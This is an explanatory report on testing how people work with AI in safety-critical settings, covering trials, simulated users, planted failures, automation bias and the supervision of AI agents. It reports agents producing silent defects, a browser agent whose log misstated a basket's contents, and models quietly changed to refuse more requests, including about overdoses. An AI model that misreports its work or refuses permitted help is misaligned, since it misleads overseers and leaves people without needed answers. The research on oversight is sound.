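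The direct way to find out is to test some participants with the AI and others without it, under both light and heavy workloads. This needs a large sample. Suppose *N* participants are divided equally among the four combinations and scores have variance σ². The estimate of the AI's average effect compares one half of the participants with the other, so its variance is 4σ²/*N*. The estimate of how much that effect changes between light and heavy workloads is a difference between two differences, and its variance is 16σ²/*N*. Detecting a change as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same rule of thumb. Few studies are large enough to do this for more than one or two features, so it is often better to test everyone under a demanding but normal workload.

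### Typical soldiers in realistic conditions

The US military has decades of experience with this kind of testing. It traditionally divides tests into two phases, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the Air Force. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications. In operational testing, representative personnel use the system to carry out a mission in its intended environment, under conditions as close as possible to combat. A radar that meets its specifications can still fail operational testing and go back to the engineers if an ordinary crew can't operate it at night in the rain.

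The Academies conclude that this strict sequence fails for AI. An aircraft changes slowly, so a test can remain valid for years. But AI models need retraining as conditions change, and they will be used in situations not covered by their training data. The Academies therefore want testing to continue after the system enters service.

A Department of Defense (DoD) manual that took effect in December 2024 adapts operational testing to AI. It requires testers to evaluate the AI model, the equipment that contains it and the human-machine team (DoD, 2024). They must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond the conditions it can handle, and whether users can recognize unexpected behaviour and react before it affects the mission. Some test data must stay hidden from the developers. Testers can add simulation to their live tests for rare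 and dangerous conditions, but they must check that the simulation accurately represents the system and its surroundings.

Civilian developers could copy most of this. They could also follow DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for the developmental phase, which recommends testing both human-machine teamwork and "calibrated trust" early enough to avoid expensive redesign. Trust is calibrated when users rely on a system about as much as its performance deserves. However, the December 2024 manual leaves a large gap by excluding generative AI, such as chatbots, until testing procedures for it mature.

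Operational testing also depends on having enough independent testers. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the Pentagon office that oversees these tests. That office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee in 2025, and large staff cuts began there in May of that year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cuts at nearly 100 civilian posts. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO's report covers weapons in general, but a shortage of testers probably affects AI more than most weapons because AI needs repeated testing.

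### Trials of an AI that keeps changing

Randomized trials of AI run into problems that drug trials seldom have. A pill stays the same during a study, and patients in the control group usually can't buy it at home. *Principles and Guidelines*, a 2026 workshop paper, adapts methods from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering to these problems. It contains 33 guidelines based on five principles:

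- Construct validity means that the trial measures what matters. Timing how fast nurses choose a dose does not show whether they choose the right one.
- Internal validity means that the AI caused the difference. If only the nurses with the AI got extra training, the training might have caused it.
- External validity concerns the other people, tasks, workplaces and versions of the AI for which the result holds.
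- Statistical conclusion validity means that there is enough data to support the size and certainty of the claimed effect. The paper recommends a stricter significance threshold than usual.
- Transparency, repeatability and verification mean that outsiders can see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

Strength on one principle doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, a perfectly randomized trial of how fast nurses work is still poor evidence of safety.

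The control group is a particular problem because its members may use AI anyway. Suppose an AI raises the rate of dangerous errors from 4% to 6% among those who use it. If only 80% of the AI group use it, their rate will be 5.6%. If 30% of the control group secretly use a similar tool, theirs will be 4.6%. The measured difference will be one percentage point, when the real effect is two. In general, if a share *a* of the AI group and a share *c* of the control group use the AI, and its effect is Δ for everyone, the measured difference is (*a* − *c*)Δ. This mixing can hide some of a harmful AI's danger as well as some of a helpful AI's benefit.

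*Principles and Guidelines* recommends tracking what each participant uses, for example with activity logs or screen recordings. The main analysis should still compare the groups as randomly assigned, because people who break the rules may differ from those who follow them. A second analysis can estimate the effect on people whose use of the AI depended on their group. In the example, dividing the measured difference of one percentage point by *a* − *c*, which is 0.5, gives two percentage points. A trial meant to show that an AI is safe should report both figures, since the first can look reassuring merely because the groups used the AI at similar rates.

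People in the control group may also give up because they didn't get the AI, or try harder to prove that they don't need it. If the AI comes with a better screen layout, the trial also measures the effect of the layout. Giving the control group the same screen with the AI features turned off prevents this.

Researchers who have run such trials report similar difficulties. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and consider only one native to language models: the system can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. One interviewee had seen a model start refusing more requests while its name stayed the same, and the earlier version was no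 longer available. The interviewee said that if you run a three-month study without knowing about such a change, "you're comparing apples and oranges."

According to Paskov and colleagues, the comparison with the control group can still be fair if an update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same time, but the result then applies to a changing product instead of one version. If the update reaches some participants before others, people in the same group are using different systems, and the researchers may not know who had which. The interviewees want AI companies to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. To keep control groups away from AI, they suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules. They also suggest an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to having used AI without losing their pay or facing another penalty.

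Realistic trials are harder to control. A two-hour laboratory session leaves little time for the AI to be updated or for colleagues to share it, whereas both can easily happen during six months on a hospital ward. Restricted laptops give a clearer comparison but remove tools that many people now use at work. Yet one interviewee, who was running a cybersecurity study, asked "who cares" about an effect measured on unrealistic tasks. The best compromise is probably to run both a short controlled test to establish that the AI changes what people do and a longer field trial to see whether the effect persists.

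The interviews are useful mainly as a list of practical difficulties. Seven of the 16 studies tested whether AI could help people cause serious harm, which raises different problems from testing whether it can help a nurse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. *Principles and Guidelines* is also limited, because nobody has yet shown that following its 33 guidelines produces better studies.

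*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects part of this approach. Its researchers tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers and concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, without aiming for statistical power (a good chance of detecting a real effect) or formally testing a hypothesis. They think regulators and designers do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer. This is reasonable when nobody knows how people will use a system, and a close description of ten people may reveal more than an average over 100. But HFES asks developers of safety-critical AI to demonstrate equivalent or improved safety, and description alone can't show this because it depends on how often harm occurs.

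### When does an update make an earlier test void?

Testing with users before every update, as the National Academies advise, is the safest policy but often too expensive. But developers who never retest will eventually rely on results for a product that no longer exists. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, almost 16 months later.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether an update matters. Suppose the old and new versions both give the right answer in 950 of the same 1,000 cases. They could be wrong about the same 50 cases, or the new version could have fixed all 50 and got 50 others wrong. If the errors have changed, nurses who had learned to double-check the kinds of cases the old version got wrong would be checking the wrong ones. Developers should compare the two versions case by case.

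Changes outside the model can matter just as much. Paskov and colleagues point out that companies change the hidden instructions, safety filters and other tools around a model, often without announcing it. If a new filter makes the AI refuse questions about overdoses, a nurse who relied on it will have to find the answer elsewhere in an emergency. A user test would normally still support a safety claim after an update that corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, but it no longer does if the update changes which cases the AI gets wrong, how it presents its answers, or when it leaves the work to the person.

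DoD requires managers to decide, before a system enters service, which changes will trigger new tests. This prevents them from deciding after an expensive update that it was too small to matter. DoD also wants testers to explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests, and to support returning to an older version if the new one causes trouble. A hospital could combine these rules with shadow mode by running the new version silently beside the old one. If the two disagree about many serious cases, the hospital can test those cases with nurses before switching.

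Test results can also become outdated even when the software stays the same. DoD lists changes in the environment as a possible reason for retesting, and users change too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said the same group of people would probably perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models.

### Can language models play the users?

If each update needs a new test, simulated users would be convenient because a developer can run hundreds of conversations overnight. The developer instructs one language model to act as a patient, gives it a list of symptoms, and has it talk to the medical chatbot under test.

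Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users can stand in for people by repeating their trial of medical chatbots with a language model in place of each participant. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
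| Simulated user with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Real person without an assigned chatbot | more often than people with one | about as often as people with one |

The simulation would have shown a developer that information was getting lost in conversation, because success at naming a condition fell by 34 percentage points when a simulated user relayed the scenario to the chatbot. With real people it fell by at least 60 points. The simulation would not have revealed any problem with choosing an action, because the simulated users did about as well as the chatbots alone.

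The simulated users were also too similar. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario differed much more. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seemed to hold back information to test the chatbot. Such differences are much of what a user test is meant to reveal.

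The simulation did not identify which scenarios would cause real people trouble, which is the most damaging result for a developer. Bean and colleagues plotted real people's scores against simulated users' scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together point for point. For choosing an action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots, so an extra 30 points in the simulation corresponded to an extra six to ten points among real people. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were essentially useless as predictions. All of these slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot. Examination questions were no better a substitute for real people. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

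One likely reason for the gap is that a language model playing a patient writes clearly and knows a lot of medicine, so it can easily recognize which symptoms matter and which of the chatbot's suggestions make sense. Newer models may be better at acting confused, forgetful or impatient, and a result from one prompt and three old chatbots doesn't show that simulation can never work. But a more capable model also knows more medicine, so it may have more knowledge to suppress when it plays an ordinary patient. Developers who believe their simulated users are realistic need to show it with a comparison like Bean and colleagues'. That comparison used healthy people playing patients, so a simulation that passed it would still have to be checked against people who are ill.

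A test can also pair real clinicians with simulated patients. *MentalHospital* (2026) uses virtual psychiatric patients to compare 12 language models with eight human experts and 14 medical trainees. On objective measures of clinical skill, the experts scored on average 37 percentage points higher than the strongest model built for medicine, and the trainees 27 points higher. But the experts scored 1.22 for expressing empathy, compared with 2.16 for the best language model. The experts may really express less empathy, or they may see little reason to comfort a simulated patient. Only a comparison with real patients could distinguish these explanations.

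Simulated users are most useful early in development. They can reveal that a chatbot gives a phone number for the wrong country or contradicts itself when a patient adds a symptom, and the developer can fix these faults before recruiting anyone. The simulated patient doesn't have to be very lifelike for this, as long as the fault is real. Finding no faults means much less, because simulated users may be better at getting help than the public.

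Simulation also saves less than it seems to when the users are ordinary adults. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, though staff time and recruitment would have added to the cost. That is very little for a company that wants to offer medical advice to millions of people. Simulation saves far more when the real users are intensive care nurses or airline pilots, who are expensive and hard to recruit.

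Simulated users also let developers test conversations that would be dangerous for real people, such as one with a suicidal teenager or with someone who has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness. No responsible researcher would create these situations for a test, so there is little real behaviour to check the simulation against. Developers can check it on safer situations that resemble the dangerous ones, such as conversations with people who are worried but not in danger, and on records of real emergencies that they have permission to use. If the chatbot gives lethal advice to a simulated teenager, that fault needs fixing whether or not a real teenager would have used the same words. But the developer can't tell from good advice in 1,000 simulated conversations how often the chatbot would fail with real teenagers.

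## How do you test what happens when the AI is wrong or stops working?

An AI that gives good advice 99 times in 100 may make no serious mistakes during a user test. The researchers will then know how people work with it when all goes well, but not whether anyone would notice an error. The National Academies want human-AI teams to withstand "off-normal situations", and the most dependable way to study these is to create them on purpose.

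### With and without the AI, on good days and bad

The basic design crosses two things. People do the task with the AI and without it, and the researchers choose cases on which the AI performs well, moderately or badly. Suppose nurses have to recognize which patients are about to need emergency care, and a test gives these invented results:

| Emergencies that nurses recognize | AI performs well | AI is mediocre | AI performs badly |
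|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| With the AI | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| Difference | +15 points | +7 points | −40 points |

If the AI performs well on 80% of real patients, moderately on 15% and badly on 5%, the share of emergencies nurses recognize is 11 percentage points higher with it than without it (0.80 × 15 + 0.15 × 7 − 0.05 × 40). A report that gave only this average would hide the 40-point loss when the AI performs badly. The average would also be useless to a hospital with different patients. If the shares there are 50%, 20% and 30%, nurses recognize three percentage points fewer emergencies with the same AI than without it. With all six figures, each hospital can calculate its own average.

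The 45% means little without the row showing how the nurses did without the AI. That row is easy to leave out, because testing people without a tool seems an odd way to learn how the tool fails. The AI may have failed on those patients because they were hard to judge, in which case the nurses might have missed them anyway. But the nurses recognized 85% of the same patients unaided, so the bad advice caused the drop.

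Researchers can expose participants to wrong AI advice in two ways. They can pick real cases that the AI gets wrong, which guarantees realistic errors but ties each error to a particular patient. Or they can write the wrong advice themselves and show it to half the participants, while the other half see correct advice about the same patient. This separates the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case, but an invented error may be less plausible than the AI's real ones, and so easier to catch. Invented errors work best when researchers copy them from the AI's mistakes on other patients.

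A crossed design also shows how far people's errors depend on the AI's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats the two as independent and calculates that a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70% will together miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), which is 14 points better than the person alone. But suppose a test shows that people miss 60% of the hazards the AI misses, because the lack of a warning reassures them. The pair then misses 18% (0.3 × 0.6), and the gain shrinks to two points, or less if people reject some correct warnings.

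### Which failures to include, and what to measure

An AI can fail in ways that place very different demands on the person using it, so a test with only one kind of failure says little about the others. On a hospital ward, the main kinds might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Why people may handle it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The AI gives a low risk score to a patient who is about to collapse | Nothing draws the nurse to the bedside |
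| False alarm | The AI reports an emergency in a stable patient | The nurse leaves someone who is sicker, or learns to ignore alarms |
| Slow drift | The scores get a little worse each week as a sensor ages | No single score looks wrong |
| Silent error | The screen freezes and keeps showing last night's scores | The display looks normal |
| Announced shutdown | The screen goes blank and an alarm sounds | The nurse must judge 20 patients at once without recent practice |

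Developers like to demonstrate announced shutdowns because people notice them immediately. For the same reason, announced shutdowns are a poor substitute for the other four, but they are the best test of whether people can still do the work by hand.

Researchers then need to record whether people detected the failure, how long they took, whether they recovered correctly and how much harm resulted. A trial can go well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a pilot may notice a fault within two seconds but press the wrong button, or notice it late but still have plenty of altitude.

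Testers also have to measure detection in the reliable condition. A nurse who distrusts every score will reject all the AI's good advice along with its errors, but would still get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors.

Average time to detection can be misleading. If six out of ten pilots notice a fault after eight seconds on average and the other four never notice, the eight-second average leaves out the four who failed. It is better to report what share of all ten had noticed after five seconds, ten seconds and so on, up to the point when nobody could have prevented the accident. Studies of how quickly drivers take over from automation have the same problem.

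Harm is the hardest to measure because a test should not cause any. In a simulator, researchers can measure how long a mannequin went without treatment or how much altitude an aircraft lost. With written cases, they usually have to settle for a judgement, such as how worried a nurse is about a patient.

### How misleading predictions affected 462 students and nurses

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, used such a judgement in a study they published in June 2025. Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) calls the study one of the largest experiments of its kind. The three engineers describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

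The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated, on a scale up to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. They worked under four conditions:

- with no help from the AI;
- with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care;
- with annotations marking the data that mattered most for the patient's condition;
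- with both the prediction and the annotations.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every version of the display also showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so participants always had evidence to check the AI against.

Participants did 53 to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

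Participants can do 120% worse because the percentages describe changes in concern "relative to how well they distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI", according to the chart caption in AI Frontiers. Suppose participants without the AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. On the natural reading of the caption, doing 60% better means widening the gap to 4.8 points. Doing 100% worse means closing it, so that participants are equally worried about everyone. At 120% worse the gap reverses, and they worry slightly more about the non-emergency patients. The percentages are not error rates, and they don't mean that twice as many patients would have come to harm.

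The figures also describe the two extremes of the AI's performance. Suppose an AI's predictions were always at one extreme or the other, producing either a 60% gain or a 108% loss, the midpoints of the two ranges. Participants would break even if the AI were right 64% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, their judgement would improve by about 52% on average, but a hospital that looked only at the average would miss the patients for whom the AI had wiped out the nurses' judgement.

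Some of those patients were easy for participants to assess on their own but hard for the algorithm. Participants got these easy cases wrong when shown a misleading prediction, even though their strengths and the algorithm's seemed complementary. From further analyses, Morey, Rayo and Woods infer that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, not that they were lazy or had decided to leave the work to the AI.

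Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. This is evidence against relying on explanations to protect users from errors, although the result may partly reflect the display. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". Another test could show whether a less dominant bar or a better explanation would change the result.

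The study's size is less of a strength than it appears. Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether experienced staff would resist the bad predictions. Recruiting students in connection with a course probably brought in some who would not have volunteered, but no real patient was at risk. The students also could not walk to the bedside, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. Most importantly, the study used only ten cases. It gives good evidence of how nursing students respond to those patients and predictions, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be with others.

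### Joint Activity Testing

The experiment applied Joint Activity Testing, a method the same laboratory has been developing since 2020, mostly in studies with 20 to 30 participants. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as measuring how people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases.

The researchers first decide what makes the work harder, such as the number of patients getting worse at once or how misleading the AI's predictions are. They build cases that run from easy to very hard, have people work through them, and plot performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method to industry, calls the result a Joint Performance Graph. The graph can show speed as well as accuracy, since a team may keep its accuracy under pressure only by slowing down.

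The most important result is how performance changes as cases get harder. Suppose nurses using display A judge 98% of easy cases correctly, 95% of moderate ones and 60% of hard ones, while nurses using display B manage 86%, 83% and 80%. Display A has the higher average, 84% against 83%, but its users do much worse on hard cases. The laboratory calls this sharp drop brittleness, and a hospital would have good reason to prefer B because of it.

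Morey and Rayo also want to use the curves to predict performance in situations that nobody has tested. This is the most ambitious and least secure part of the method, because a graph can show that a team is brittle within the range tested but not that it is sound outside it. Anyone who had tested display A only on easy and moderate cases would have seen a drop of three points and predicted about 92% for the hard ones, but the actual result was 60%. The curve for display B might fall just as steeply beyond its last point.

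In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods concede that the method takes planning and expertise, and that it costs more and takes longer than automated tests of an algorithm. They are writing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. They also warn against treating it as a way to find faults and patch them one by one, since every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. They think the aim should be to help people recognize and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. That aim is sound, but a developer who knows that the AI misses a particular kind of emergency should still fix that fault.

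### Complacency in the laboratory

The finding that people do worse with bad advice than with none predates modern AI. Sarter and Schroeder reported it for pilots in 2001, after having 27 of them fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots flew without help, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do about it. Each pilot encountered both accurate and inaccurate information, so the experiment had the same crossed design as the table above.

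Accurate information helped pilots with either display. Pilots given inaccurate information handled the ice worse than those who had no help, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the safer choice unless the system is perfectly reliable. A pilot who reads a description still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the description is wrong. Each group had only nine pilots, so the comparison between displays is suggestive at best, but it gives designers a reason to test a version of their system that describes the situation without telling users what to do.

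Those pilots showed automation bias by following bad advice. Complacency is a different problem, in which people check a system less because it has usually worked. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

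After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference.

Each of these results affects how to plan a test. A 15-minute session would have ended before the problem appeared. A session of any length would have missed it if participants had only watched the AI, so they need other work to do. Researchers who vary the AI's reliability during a session, perhaps to fit in more failures, may keep participants more alert than they would be at work.

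Mica Endsley, who studies pilots' and operators' awareness of their situation, generalized from such findings in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less able they are to take over. Endsley's slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, list loss of vigilance, changes in the information people receive and passive processing among the causes.

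More reliable automation can be safer even if people become much worse at catching its failures. Suppose an old system fails once in 100 hours and people miss 10% of its failures, which gives one missed failure in 1,000 hours. A new system fails once in 1,000 hours, but people miss 40% of its failures. That gives one missed failure in 2,500 hours, so the new system is safer. A tenfold improvement in reliability can increase missed failures only if people used to miss fewer than one in ten, because they can't miss more than all of them. People's tendency to miss more failures as automation becomes more reliable is a reason to measure how much protection they still provide, instead of counting on them as a safeguard.

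Later reviews mostly support the pattern. Slides hosted by the National Academies summarize a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others, which found that people with more automation know less about the situation while everything is working. The slides explain that these people stop looking at the process and so don't notice the failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If rejecting the AI's advice takes one click in the test but a written justification in the hospital, the test will overstate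 how well people resist the AI's errors.

Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and others found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this overall loss disappears among the studies from 2022 and 2023, and that the combination beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI. Even when the AI alone is best, a team that falls short of it can still do better than people working without AI, which is the comparison that matters for manual operation.

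A more basic doubt is whether laboratory results apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher Kaber that models of automation based on how people process information may not describe operators in complex real systems, and that predictions and real-life observations differ frustratingly often. Control room operators have colleagues, procedures and years of shared experience, which a student with a simulated fuel gauge lacks. These could help operators catch failures, or lead everyone to assume that someone else is checking. Laboratory results are a good guide to what to look for, but measuring the size of the effect in a particular workplace requires a test that resembles that workplace.

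Performance losses can also be large outside the laboratory. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

### Supervising AI agents

The same problem now arises with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little or no help. People see an AI's advice before they act on it, but they often see an agent's work only when it is done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies what can go wrong, including errors that nobody notices before later steps build on them, and failed interventions, in which a person recognizes the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over but doesn't regain control. A test therefore has to include someone pressing the stop button and a record of everything the agent does afterwards.

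Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a visible failure, and one with a silent defect. The solution with the silent defect passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

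Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking supervisors whether they are sure evidently cannot replace planting an error and checking whether they find it.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks, but often what they did could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, understood that evidence in 30, and went on to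 fix the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. A test that recorded only whether people "reviewed the output" would have scored this group at over 90%.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Morey, Rayo and Woods report that in their own field, neither familiarity with AI nor years of experience reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes. The two studies therefore agree about experience with AI but differ on skill. Skill may help more with code, which a person can run and test, than with predicting what will happen to a patient.

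The experiment has no group that worked without the agent, so it covers only half the conditions in the crossed design and can't show whether people with an agent produce more defects than people who write the code themselves.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed two. On a harder task, working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

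The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These numbers are rough because only 12 people took part, but they still show why it is dangerous to measure only time to detection, which would have made the new display look like a clear success.

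*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and so don't reflect how people really supervise AI. The objection applies to both of these experiments. In ordinary work, a developer may supervise an agent for months and approve hundreds of its requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who do this stop paying attention to what they approve and gradually lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. Their argument is based on earlier research, not a new experiment, and a single laboratory session can't confirm or refute it. Testing it would mean planting errors in the first week and again after several months, and comparing the results with those of people who had kept working by hand.

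### The first failure

When researchers plant errors in a test, only the first failure resembles a real one, because participants then start to expect traps, which people at work don't. After failing a task in the first round, one programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second.

Averaging over repeated failures can hide how often people miss the first one. Suppose 40% of people miss the first failure, but they are then on guard and only 10% miss each of the next nine. The average over all ten is 13%, so a developer who reports only that figure understates the risk of missing a first failure by a factor of about three.

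If only first failures count, each participant supplies one useful observation, however long the session. A study needs about 200 people in each group, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed emergencies from 10% without the AI to 20% with it. Testing all five kinds of failure in the table above takes 2,000 people if each person can face only one. If complacency takes half a day to develop, the test takes 1,000 working days of participants' time. Few developers of medical software could find that many nurses, let alone pay them.

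People may relax quickly after seeing an AI fail. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. If people do relax that fast, researchers could test each participant several times, with a few uneventful tasks between failures. But this evidence is too weak to design a safety test around. The second group had only six people, and the paper's overall counts imply one more success than these figures contain, which matters when that group had only one success. Participants also improved from the first round to the second, which suggests that some of the extra care lasted, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

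Researchers have several other ways to reduce the cost, and they suit different purposes.

Researchers can plant several failures and, without any extra work, report the first separately. The later failures are still useful for studying recovery, because a person who is on guard may notice the fault at once and still not know what to do about it. In a small study the result for the first failure will be imprecise, but readers can at least see it. The order of the failures has to vary between participants, or the researchers can't tell whether people missed the first one because it came first or because it was hard to notice.

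Another approach is to use alert participants as a best case. If people who know that the AI makes mistakes still miss a dangerous one, unsuspecting people will hardly do better. The participants in Morey, Rayo and Woods's experiment saw predictions of varying quality within ten cases, far more variety than a good hospital system would show, and the misleading ones still overrode their judgement. A small test of this kind can be enough to reject a design but not to approve one, because good results might only reflect the participants' suspicion.

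Longer sessions with fewer failures are closer to real work, and the findings of Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that the first 20 minutes should contain no failures. However, most of the session then produces no information about failures. Long sessions make sense in a simulator that pilots or nurses already visit for training, where the time without failures is still useful.

Researchers can also wait for failures to happen naturally in a field trial. These failures are realistic, but they may be too rare to measure, and the worst are the ones nobody noticed or recorded. To find those, someone has to review the cases later with better information, such as what eventually happened to the patient.

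For a safety-critical system, the most sensible plan is probably to use the large sample to test the one or two failures that could kill someone, with each participant experiencing only one failure, and to test the other failures by exposing each participant to repeated failures.

A hospital could also keep planting failures after the test ends, by occasionally showing staff a wrong score for an invented patient. Staff would then be alert to planted failures in their ordinary work too, so that alertness would no longer make the test results unrepresentative. However, the invented cases would waste time and cause some loss of trust in the AI, and a nurse busy with an invented emergency might be late for a real one. Staff would also have to agree in advance to being deceived occasionally, at unpredictable times.

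## What must people agree to before a test, and who reviews it?

A nurse can agree to a test in which researchers make the AI sometimes give bad advice, but cannot agree on behalf of the patient who would receive the wrong dose. Most realistic tests put two groups at risk. The first is operators, such as nurses, drivers and pilots, who use the system while researchers study how well they do. The second is patients, passengers and passers-by, who may be harmed if the operator and the AI get something wrong, and who sometimes don't know about the test. Research rules protect operators fairly well, and patients too when researchers collect data about them, but they hardly cover passers-by.

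### What makes consent informed

Informed consent is a voluntary agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what could go wrong. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2018) lets researchers obtain it in writing or orally. They must explain the study's purpose, duration, procedures and foreseeable risks, and tell people that they can refuse or leave without penalty.

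The most important thing to tell people about an AI before a test is how it fails. Patients can make a better decision if they are told that the system recommends a wrong dose for about one patient in 20, and that their nurse may not notice, than if they are given only the reassuring description that it is 95% accurate. People may sign a form without understanding it, so careful researchers first ask them to explain the main risk in their own words.

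Consent also has to be voluntary, and people must be able to withdraw it. Withdrawing is easy in a simulator, where a pilot can ask to stop, but harder on a motorway, where a driver still has to bring the car to a safe place. A patient can stop researchers from collecting more data but can't undo a treatment already received.

Withdrawal can also distort the results. Suppose 30 of 100 nurses using the AI miss an emergency, and 10 of them are embarrassed and ask the researchers to delete their data. The recorded share who missed it falls from 30% to 22% (20 out of 90), and the AI looks safer than it is. Researchers can't refuse these requests, but they can report how many people withdrew and at what point.

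### What an ethics board weighs

An ethics board reviews a study before it starts. In the United States, these are called institutional review boards and are governed by a federal policy known as the Common Rule, published in the government's online regulations (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in the review. The institution's officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected.

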